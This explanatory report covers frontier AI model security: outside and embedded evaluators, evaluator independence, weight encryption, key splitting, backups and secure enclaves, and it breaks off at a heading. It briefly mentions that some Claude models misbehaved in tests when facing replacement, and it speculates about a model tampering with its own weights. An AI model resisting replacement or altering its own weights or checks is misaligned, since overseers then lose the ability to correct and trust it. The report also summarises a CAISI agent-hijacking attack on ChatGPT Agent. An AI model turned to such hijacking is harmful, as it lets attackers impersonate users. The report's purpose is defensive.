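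Some government testing does not involve classified knowledge. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI's team used this access to learn how the system was built, then attacked it after release. The team found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker and combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and let the attacker impersonate the user on other websites. Knowing the design probably helped the team, which is a reason to give testers access before release.

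Any visitor adds ways to lose a model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort them into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that persists after the evaluation should have ended

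The authors wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and drew on three online workshops in late 2025 and 39 experts in all. They pair the risk categories with six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, and rate the severity of each combination. This means an evaluator who only sends queries needn't face the same checks as one who studies the model's internals. For each risk, they propose technical, procedural or contractual controls and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible. They also want developers and evaluators to agree on common access tiers and security standards, and to revise both as threats change.

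The framework gives the two sides something specific to negotiate over, but its ratings are expert judgements, not counts of actual incidents, and the authors call them indicative. Google supported the project, and developers took part in the workshops. The framework leaves out government testers.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. An evaluator who stays for months can watch a model during training and ask its developers why they made a decision, which is hard to do in a short test before release.

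Publication soon became the main dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and that it reserved the right to approve reports only from evaluators it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already published principles for assessors that include time to fix problems before publication. Computer security researchers commonly give companies such time, though it also gives companies some control over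 when bad news appears.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun working inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, with METR alone in the highest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table gives the terms that CNA, Clubic and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* report for four of these arrangements.

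| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator does and sees | Main limits | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, desks and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | METR; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report | One narrow subject | Anthropic must approve |
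| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, who study whether models work against their developers' controls | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI; approved employees only | Apollo; OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models and documents | Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

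METR's first task at OpenAI covers misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire studies the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

METR's evaluators at Anthropic use company hardware, so they have little reason to take files away. But they leave with what they have learned, which is why Anthropic restricts information about its models' architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, and that it will consider sharing architecture information after an internal review if the need justifies it.

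OpenAI lets assessors see much less than an employee can. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

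Apollo Research also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule keeps office rumours out of the report, but it also means a worried employee can do little more than suggest where Apollo should look. Employees may hesitate to do even that because, according to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information in an outside safety collaboration. All three have criticised the new terms.

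EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December, when the pilot was still at an early stage, that the restrictions might prevent it from reaching a definitive answer. So far, the embedded programmes have produced more detail about evaluators' access than about the models.

### Whether a guest can be independent

The companies choose their evaluators, decide what to show them and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may lose access to the next model and then have much less to publish. This risk can affect what evaluators write even if no one threatens them. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation of OpenAI would not give OpenAI the final say over much of what the investigators examine.

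Money can add to the problem. Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such commercial ties. Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it still has a reason to keep a business partner happy. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

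METR's record is the best reply to the objection. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the overall argument, as well as the small sample and framing of the staff survey Anthropic relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, but METR is unusually well known, and dropping it would attract attention. A new evaluator that needs approval to publish is in a weaker position.

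An evaluator who refuses a developer's terms can usually test only what the public can use, and so learns little about training or unreleased models. It seems better, then, to accept restricted access and publish the restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its limits as an essential part of the agreement with OpenAI. Readers can then give less weight to conclusions based on partial evidence, although they cannot tell what a redaction hides.

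*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes changes to make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Auditors would disclose financial ties and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People who moved between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before starting the new role. The paper calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors without making them rely on the company. It also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", similar to the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

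They also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit proves. At AAL-1, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and an examination of the company as a whole. At AAL-4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the authors say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. METR's access at Anthropic appears to be a step towards AAL-2. OpenAI's pilots have narrower subjects, so readers learn less from them about the company as a whole.

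To protect secrets, the paper proposes showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement, and having AI systems summarise what is too sensitive to share. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and in some cases regulators would read the full one. The paper has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of auditing and would benefit from more demand for it.

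Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for the regulator and cannot be dismissed by the bank. Few laws give AI evaluators similar independence. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as a reason for its programme. The accord commits its signatories to outside audits, but it is voluntary.

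Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the model, including its source code. In the United States, Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits of frontier developers. Under California's SB 53, large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but they don't have to use any.

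The EU already imposes a stronger duty on very large online platforms. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* points out that the EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors access to source code and all data relevant to the audit. The platforms still hire and pay those auditors, so a legal duty to admit auditors doesn't settle who should choose them.

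## Encrypted storage, keys and backup copies

Controls on staff and visitors protect a model only if the company knows where all its copies are. A training run that saves its progress every three hours for 90 days produces 720 copies, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished model. The company will also want backups at another site in case a building burns down. Encryption makes these copies much less useful to a thief, but the company then has to keep the keys secret without losing them.

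### Keys that encrypt other keys

An encryption key is a long random number. AES-256, the usual cipher for stored files, uses 256-bit keys. Nobody can try every possible key, so an attacker looks for the key or for an unencrypted copy of the file. RAND asks for at least 128-bit encryption of weights at SL1 and 256-bit encryption at SL2.

Large companies usually use two layers of keys, an arrangement called envelope encryption. The storage software creates a new data key for each of the model's files and encrypts the file with it. It then sends the data key to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds a master key and never releases it. The HSM encrypts, or wraps, the data key. The software stores the wrapped key beside the file and erases the unencrypted copy. To open the file later, the software sends the wrapped key to the HSM, which unwraps it if the request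 comes from an authorised account.

The HSM therefore handles only small keys. If the company replaces its master key, it has to rewrap 32 kilobytes of data keys, without encrypting the 2 TB of weights again. Cloud companies may add further layers. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Google Cloud Key Management Service?* describes four at Google, with a backup of the master key on hardware devices.

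Google Cloud encrypts all the data it stores, including on backup media, and manages the keys by default. This prevents someone who steals a disk from reading its data, but not someone who has stolen an account with permission to read a file, because the storage service decrypts the file for that account. Customers can add their own keys. They can also keep keys in a system outside Google Cloud, which receives a reason with every request to use a key.

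Encryption keeps a file's contents secret, but the company also needs to know whether anyone has changed the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which changes if even one weight is altered. The company computes the hash when it saves the file, then computes it again before loading the file and checks that the two match. An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it, so the company signs the hash with a private key that it keeps elsewhere. The signature should also cover the model's version number, because otherwise an attacker could substitute an older file with a valid signature, such as a version from before safety training.

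The software that guards the weights needs the same check. At SL3, RAND recommends keeping a read-only reference copy, or "gold image", of this software and frequently comparing the running copies with it. These checks reveal only changes made after the company took the hash. If an attacker tampered with the file before then, the company will have signed the tampered version.

### One checkpoint from training to service

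A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The table follows one from the training cluster to a machine that answers customers.

| Stage | What happens | Can someone with control of the machine read the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | AI chips update the weights | Yes, in memory |
| Saving | The cluster copies the weights to ordinary memory, sometimes to a local disk, and encrypts them | Yes, until the software erases the temporary copies |
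| Storage and backup | Encrypted files and wrapped keys go to two or more sites | No |
| Preparation | Engineers finish training the model, round its weights and divide them among chips | Yes, on every machine that does this work |
| Delivery | The encrypted result travels to the serving site | No |
| Loading | The serving machine obtains the data keys and decrypts the files | Yes |
| Serving | The model answers requests | Yes, in memory, unless a secure enclave protects it |

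*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, points out that even if the serving machine has a secure enclave, the finished weights normally exist unencrypted outside it first, during preparation. The guide suggests hardening the machines that prepare the weights and destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one exists. The more thorough option is to train and prepare the model inside an enclave from the start.

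At the loading stage, security depends on where the company runs its key management service, the system that holds the master key and decides who may use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

- The cloud that serves the model is the most convenient. But an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can find the encrypted weights, edit the key policy to authorise himself and decrypt them.
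- A machine that the developer runs elsewhere avoids that risk. The developer then has to build a secure key service itself and protect its connection to the cloud.
- The secure enclave that runs the model can also generate and hold the key, which then never leaves it. The guide reads RAND's SL4 and SL5 as requiring this. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, though, so a restart could erase the key.

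In the first two cases, the key service can refuse to release a key until the serving machine proves through attestation which software it is running. The guide also suggests logging every decryption. For especially risky models, it suggests keeping the key service offline except when the company has to load the weights, which would prevent an intruder from sending it requests at any other time.

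### Why spare copies help thieves

A RAND list of security controls recommends regularly backing up weights in secure locations, partly to prevent theft. That reason seems wrong because each backup is another file to steal, although backups do let a company recover a model that someone has deleted or altered.

Suppose each storage site independently has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy and a 0.1 percent chance of a theft (both figures are invented). A company with three readable copies loses the model only if all three sites lose their copies in the same year. The chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A thief needs only one copy, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.3 percent. Compared with keeping a single copy, keeping three makes loss 10,000 times less likely but theft about three times as likely.

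If the company encrypts all three copies, it faces the same problem with the key. If it keeps the key in one place, it again has a 1 percent chance of losing the model, because the surviving files are useless without the key. If it keeps the key in three places, it again has a 0.3 percent chance of theft.

### Splitting the key among five holders

Threshold secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, lets a company divide a key into five shares so that any three rebuild it and any two reveal nothing. It works because three points determine a parabola but two do not.

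Suppose the key is 5. The company picks two more numbers at random, here 4 and 2, and forms the polynomial f(x) = 5 + 4x + 2x². It gives the five holders the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 11, 21, 35, 53 and 75. The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can recover it by calculating 3 × 11 − 3 × 21 + 35 = 5. Any other three holders can do the same with different multipliers.

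With ordinary whole numbers, a holder can still learn something about the key from a single share. Holder 2's share is the key plus two even numbers, so she can tell from 21 that the key is odd. Real schemes prevent this by keeping only the remainder after division by a prime number. With 17 as the prime, the shares become 11, 4, 1, 2 and 7, and the first three give 3 × 11 − 3 × 4 + 1 = 22, which leaves a remainder of 5. Holders 1 and 2 now learn nothing about the key, even together, because every key from 0 to 16 fits their shares equally well. For example, 6 + 11x + 11x² would have given them the same 11 and 4. The prime has to be larger than any possible key, and a real key is a 256-bit number.

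Suppose each holder, like each storage site above, has a 1% chance per year of losing their share and a 0.1% chance of having it stolen. The company loses the key if at least three of the five holders lose their shares. There are ten ways to pick three holders from five, so the yearly chance of this is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000. A thief also needs three shares, and the yearly chance of getting them is about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million. The table shows how both chances change with the threshold.

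| Shares needed, out of five | Chance per year of losing the key | Chance per year of key theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (five full copies) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 200 |
| 2 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 billion |
| 5 | 1 in 20 | 1 in a quadrillion |

These calculations assume that the encrypted files survive. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them adds only one in a million to the risk of losing the data. The calculations also assume that each holder's share is lost or stolen independently of the others, which is much harder to guarantee. If all five holders use the same software, and there is a one in 10,000 chance per year that a flaw in it exposes every share, the chance of key theft is also about one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times higher than the figure in the table. The holders should therefore work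 in different buildings, use different equipment and report to different managers.

Rebuilding the key creates another weak point, because the whole key then exists on one machine. The holders should combine their shares inside an HSM. Gathering three people is a reasonable way to open a backup once a year, but it would be impractical for a model that restarts every day. (Cryptographers also use secret sharing to compute on hidden data without rebuilding it, but here it only stores the key.)

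At SL5, RAND would forbid any alternative way to retrieve a lost key, even if this means losing the data forever. A split key seems compatible with this rule only if combining the shares is the normal way to obtain the key. If the company also keeps a complete copy for daily use, the shares become the kind of recovery system RAND wants to exclude.

### How copies escape

These figures don't apply to a copy the company has forgotten. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that "insecure backups of the model weights may defeat their confidentiality", no matter how well the running model is protected.

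Encryption does not protect backups if attackers can get the keys. The real attacks RAND cites include the 2022 breach of LastPass, which makes a password manager. Attackers hacked an engineer's home computer and took the contents of a corporate vault, including keys to the company's cloud backups. They then copied the backups.

Researchers make copies for convenience. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at AI laboratories sometimes still stored weights on their own hardware and laptops. RAND's SL2 rules this out. It allows untracked copies on internal servers only if the company prevents or regularly searches for copies that break its rules. At SL3, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the EU's Code of Practice also calls for developers to prevent copying to unmanaged devices.

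A search finds only copies that still look like model files, so it may miss a compressed archive or a backup of a whole laptop. RAND suggests planting a fake copy of the weights that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, although many of the experts it consulted thought such traps were ineffective.

Permissions can also outlast the reason for granting them. RAND's notes include another case, from 2023, in which Microsoft learned that its AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data. The researchers had meant to share some AI files with the public, but their link gave access to a whole storage account, including backups of two employees' computers, and they had set it to expire in 2051. Encryption at rest would not have helped, because the link granted permission to read the files. At SL3, RAND recommends that permissions expire unless someone renews them.

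Deletion is the hardest step to check. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends erasing a drive before reusing or discarding it, by overwriting it, erasing its memory blocks or destroying the encryption key. Destroying the key is fastest and makes every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten ones, but it works only if nobody has kept the key or a readable copy of the file. Even a company that can prove it wiped a particular drive can't prove that no other copy exists. The same problem arises when an evaluator promises to delete borrowed weights or a developer promises to delete an evaluator's questions.

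A split key helps a little here. If three of the five holders destroy their shares, the other two can't rebuild the key, even if they break their promise to destroy theirs. Outsiders still have to trust that those three kept no copies and that nobody saved the whole key earlier.

### Training data

Training data need the same encryption and backups as weights, but tampering is a bigger concern, because the data arrive from many sources and engineers alter them repeatedly before training. A company therefore needs a record of where each item came from and what happened to it.

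The NSA's guidance, written with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and published in May 2025, recommends a signed, append-only ledger for this record. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new entry. For example, when a supplier delivers a collection of medical texts, the company records its source and hash and signs the entry. When an engineer removes duplicates, she stores the result as a new version and signs a second entry describing the change. If anyone later edits the first entry, its hash will no longer match the one in the second.

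Hashes also reveal changes made outside the company. Some large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired address can replace the picture that later users download. Users can detect the swap if the list's compiler recorded a hash of the original picture. Neither a hash nor a signature shows whether the original was accurate, and a signature shows only who vouched for the file. The agencies therefore also want companies to check data before storing them and to ask suppliers to certify that the data contain nothing known to be compromised.

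According to the guidance, an append-only database conflicts with the need to delete old material. One solution is to put only hashes and descriptions in the database and keep the data elsewhere. The company can then delete a person's records on request and still show that the records existed and when it deleted them. Some descriptions may also be sensitive, so the database needs access controls.

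Companies should classify data by sensitivity and give each class suitable encryption and access rules. For personal data, the agencies recommend masking, which replaces real details with realistic invented ones. A masked hospital record might show a plausible age and diagnosis but omit the patient's name. The agencies also describe differential privacy, which adds measured random noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. More noise gives more privacy but can make the model less accurate.

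A company should delete the hazardous material it filters out of its training data, or store it under different keys from the main collection and let fewer people open it. If a filter removes 10,000 documents on dangerous pathogens from a collection of several billion, the training set becomes safer to use, but the rejected documents form a small, well-sorted set that would help anyone who wants to build a weapon, as would even a list of their titles.

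The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, such as defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, rather than for the few companies that train the largest models. Most of the advice still applies to those companies, but it is general. For example, the agencies recommend that storage devices comply with FIPS 140-3, an American standard for encryption hardware and software, but let each organisation choose how strict a level it needs.

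### Old models that a company must keep guarding

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists, although destroying unused models could reduce its exposure. The company wants to be able to bring old models back because some users value them and researchers can still learn from them. It also cites evidence that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and the more speculative possibility that models have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

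The commentator thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. Anthropic calls preservation a small, low-cost step. The disks are certainly cheap, but security costs more because the company must now protect a growing collection of models indefinitely. Old models become less valuable to rivals, but a thief could still remove their safety training.

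A retired model is easier to protect in one respect, since no serving machine needs to hold it in memory. The company can keep encrypted copies at several sites and split the key, but it has to maintain the shares. Using the odds above, if nobody checks or replaces the five shares for 30 years, the chance of losing the key is about 11 percent and the chance of theft is about one in 4,000. If the holders renew their shares every year, those chances fall to about 0.03 percent and one in 3 million. To renew the shares, each holder adds the matching share of a new random polynomial whose value at x = 0 is zero. The key stays the same, but a share stolen last year can't be combined with this year's shares to recover it.

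The encryption has to last just as long, because a thief can copy an encrypted file now and wait for a way to open it. The NSA considers AES-256 resistant to quantum computers, but quantum computers could break some older methods of wrapping and exchanging keys. Replacing those methods later won't protect copies that a thief already has.

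## How a secure enclave protects a running model

Encryption protects stored weights, but a machine has to decrypt them to run the model. A secure enclave hides the decrypted weights from the machine's operator and lets the developer check which software is running inside the enclave before sending the decryption key.

Most enclaves for large models are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer. Cloud companies run many of them on one server under a supervising program called a hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it supervises. The hypervisor can start and stop a confidential virtual machine, but if it reads that machine's memory, it gets only encrypted data.

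### From power-on to the first answer

Enclaves depend on secret numbers that the chip maker burns into each processor. As Trask and colleagues explain, the processor derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the chip maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The cloud company owns the chip but should have no way to learn the private key.

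Each time an enclave starts, the processor also creates a new key for encrypting memory. The processor encrypts data when writing it to the memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back, so programs in the enclave run as usual. The key stays in dedicated hardware. Software inside the enclave must separately encrypt anything it saves to disk, using keys that exist only in protected memory.

Memory encryption hides the enclave's contents from the operator, but the developer also needs to know what program is inside. Otherwise, the operator could start an enclave whose program sends the operator the weights. So each layer of the system measures the next (computes a hash of it) before running it. The processor measures the virtual machine's firmware, the firmware measures the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel measures the program that will load the model.

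The results go into a register that software can add to but can't overwrite. If Fᵢ is the i-th file and H is a hash function, each step calculates a new register value Rᵢ from the old one:

Rᵢ = H(Rᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(Fᵢ)), starting from R₀ = 0

The sign ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every file and the order in which the machine loaded them.

A simplified example shows how altering one file changes the result. Each file's hash is a two-digit number. To update the register, the machine multiplies the old value by 10, adds the new file's hash and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

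| File loaded | Hash of approved file | Register | Hash with altered kernel | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Kernel | 45 | 68 | 46 | 69 |
| Model loader | 30 | 31 | 30 | 41 |

The altered kernel can't remove its own entry, because the firmware recorded it before the kernel started. But the kernel controls the next entry, so under the toy rule it could record 20 instead of 30 for the loader and bring the register back to 31. A real hash function such as SHA-384 prevents this, because nobody knows a practical way to find an entry that produces a chosen result.

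To verify the enclave, the developer's key service sends it a nonce, a random number used only once. The enclave also generates a temporary key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then requests an attestation report, which contains the measurements and is tied to both the nonce and the temporary public key. In *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source prototype for running language models privately, the report contains a single hash of the nonce and the public key joined together.

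On Intel processors, a separate signing enclave on the same server signs the report with a key that Intel has certified (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026, *ENCLAVEX*). The signature prevents the operator from editing the report. Without the nonce, however, the operator could send a report from before someone changed the software. Without the public key, the operator could send its own public key with a genuine report from an honest enclave, then decrypt whatever the developer sent back.

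The key service checks that the certificates lead back to the chip maker, that the nonce and public key match, and that the measurements equal the expected values. It should also check that the enclave isn't in debug mode, which would let the operator look inside. If every check passes, the service encrypts the model's decryption key with the enclave's temporary public key. The operator's software relays this message but can't decrypt it. The enclave then fetches the encrypted weights from ordinary storage, decrypts them and starts answering requests.

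Users can make the same checks and encrypt their prompts so that only the enclave can read them. If they don't, the cloud's usual web service decrypts the prompts and forwards them, which protects the weights but exposes the prompts to the cloud operator. Before the answer leaves the machine, OpenPcc also erases the decrypted prompt and the intermediate results the model saved while processing it.

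When the enclave stops, the processor destroys the memory key, so nobody can read what remains in the memory chips. A restarted enclave has to pass attestation again before it receives the weights. Schambach and colleagues measured about 1.2 seconds for attesting a processor and GPU together, with the verifier on the same server, and *OpenPcc* reports about 2 seconds using Intel's online service. The operator can still switch the enclave off at any time, because an enclave protects secrecy but doesn't guarantee service.

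### What a matching measurement proves

A valid signature shows that a genuine chip loaded software with a particular hash. If the verifier doesn't recognise that hash, the software could be anything, including a program that sends the weights to the operator. Nobody can reconstruct software from its hash, so the verifier needs another way to find out which software the hash identifies.

With reproducible builds, anyone who compiles the enclave's published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same measurement. Ordinary builds often differ slightly, for example because the compiler adds the date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note in their 2025 design guide that every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished program into an enclave. Any party can then build the enclave, because the others can rebuild it and compare the results. Trask and colleagues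 point out that a single honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution.

If a build isn't reproducible, the guide suggests using analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or relying on a third party's build. Both options seem weaker, since a tool can miss a well-hidden change and the third party is one more organisation to trust. Large companies don't yet offer full reproducibility. *OpenPcc* found that Apple publishes the software images for its private AI service but only part of the source, and that Google publishes neither for its equivalent service. OpenPcc is an alternative to both services, so its builders stand to gain from the comparison.

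Reproducible builds help only if the source code is sound. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. In a confidential virtual machine, it includes an entire operating system and the program that runs the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore advise starting with an empty software image and adding only the libraries the program needs.

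Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions), because chip makers keep the source secret. Trask and colleagues argue that this requires little extra trust, since users already rely on the chip maker to vouch for the reports. These layers are also the same for every customer, so a cloud operator can't target one customer with a special version.

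A verifier with a strict policy can refuse processors whose firmware is too old, but the OpenPcc prototype accepts processors that Intel's service labels out of date. GPUs add more code that outsiders can't inspect. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that NVIDIA has published some components of its GPU protection but keeps most closed.

A measurement records what the enclave loaded, so it doesn't by itself detect later changes in memory. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that runs SSH, a program for remote login. An administrator could log in after the enclave has sent its report and change the code, and the report would still look correct. The enclave's software therefore has to leave out remote login and anything else that would let someone change the code.

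Many cloud providers use Kubernetes to manage programs, and Schambach and colleagues warn that a Kubernetes administrator can normally open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system gives keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and it disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory.

Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could also detect a model tampering with its own weights or test software, because the hash would stop matching and the enclave would halt. The hash chain described above wouldn't do this on its own. The enclave would also need a component that keeps measuring memory while the model runs and that the model can't interfere with.

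"Attestation" also has a broader meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses it for technical assurances about properties such as a model's performance and fairness. An enclave's report doesn't cover performance or fairness, but it can help an evaluator confirm which model she tested if the software also measures the weights. She still has to run the tests to assess those properties.

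### Extending the enclave to GPUs

A processor's enclave can run a language model without a GPU. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters in Intel enclaves and found that the protection reduced throughput by less than 10 percent and increased latency by less than 20 percent. These figures compare a processor with and without protection, not a processor with a GPU. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) concludes that models with 70 billion parameters need GPUs because processors can't read the weights from memory fast enough.

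A GPU is a separate device with its own memory, so the protection must cover both the GPU and its connection to the processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches. A GPU with native support isolates its own memory, disables debugging tools and signs its own attestation report. If a GPU lacks these features, engineers can bridge to it from the processor's enclave, using the hardware or hypervisor to block all other access to the GPU. They call bridging "not airtight" because data travel to the GPU unencrypted.

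NVIDIA's GPUs work with an enclave on the processor, which decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. The weights are therefore readable in both the processor's enclave and the GPU's, and a flaw in either could expose them. A native GPU could work without the processor's enclave because it would obtain the decryption key itself, and the processor would only pass along encrypted data. The draft SL5 Standard calls for GPUs that don't depend on the processor's enclave.

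NVIDIA's Hopper generation was the first GPU family to have this protection, according to *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). The GPU signs a report that includes a nonce, much as the processor does. The verifier checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's published reference values.

The processor's enclave and the GPU then agree on a shared key. Neither can read the other's protected memory directly, so they exchange data through a bounce buffer, an area of ordinary memory where one side writes encrypted data and the other reads and decrypts it.

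Sources disagree about what protects the GPU's own memory. *OpenPcc* describes the H100, a Hopper chip, as encrypting it. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe NVIDIA's GPUs as blocking outside access to protected memory without encrypting it. The difference matters mainly if an attacker can physically tap the memory, which is hard because the memory is in the same package as the GPU's processor.

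Large models also need links between GPUs, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left out of their design. On Hopper, one customer gets a whole group of connected GPUs, so no other customer shares the links. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the newer Blackwell generation encrypts NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs, for up to eight GPUs. Several customers can then use different GPUs in one server. Yin and Wang tested this with two customers at once on B300s, which are Blackwell GPUs, and each customer saw only its own two GPUs.

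But the cloud operator still runs the software that configures the switches between the GPUs, and Yin and Wang found that customers can't verify that software through attestation. They advise cloud companies to disclose this.

| Technology | What it isolates | Main protection | Who vouches for it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine on an Intel processor | Encrypted memory with checks against tampering | Intel | The whole guest operating system needs checking |
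| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine on an AMD processor | Encrypted memory with checks against tampering | AMD | The whole guest operating system needs checking |
| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A separate virtual machine on an Amazon server | Isolation by Amazon's hardware and hypervisor; one local channel to the outside | Amazon | Amazon also runs the cloud |
| NVIDIA Hopper | A GPU used with a processor enclave | Isolated GPU memory; encrypted link to the processor | NVIDIA | Several linked GPUs must go to one customer as a group |
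| NVIDIA Blackwell | One to eight GPUs used with a processor enclave | As Hopper, plus encrypted links between GPUs | NVIDIA | Attestation doesn't cover the software that configures the switches |

Nitro offers less protection against Amazon itself, because Amazon both runs the servers and vouches for them. Amazon says it designed the system so that its own staff have no access, and NCC Group, a security company, has reviewed that claim. With TDX or SEV-SNP on a rented server, a dishonest cloud operator would normally need the chip maker's help or a flaw in the chip to break the protection.

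Eight B300s have about 2.3 TB of memory in total, so a 2 TB model would leave little room for processing requests. A larger model needs several servers. Yin and Wang didn't test encrypted links between servers, and neither did Asad and Grunseid (2026) in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

### The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design

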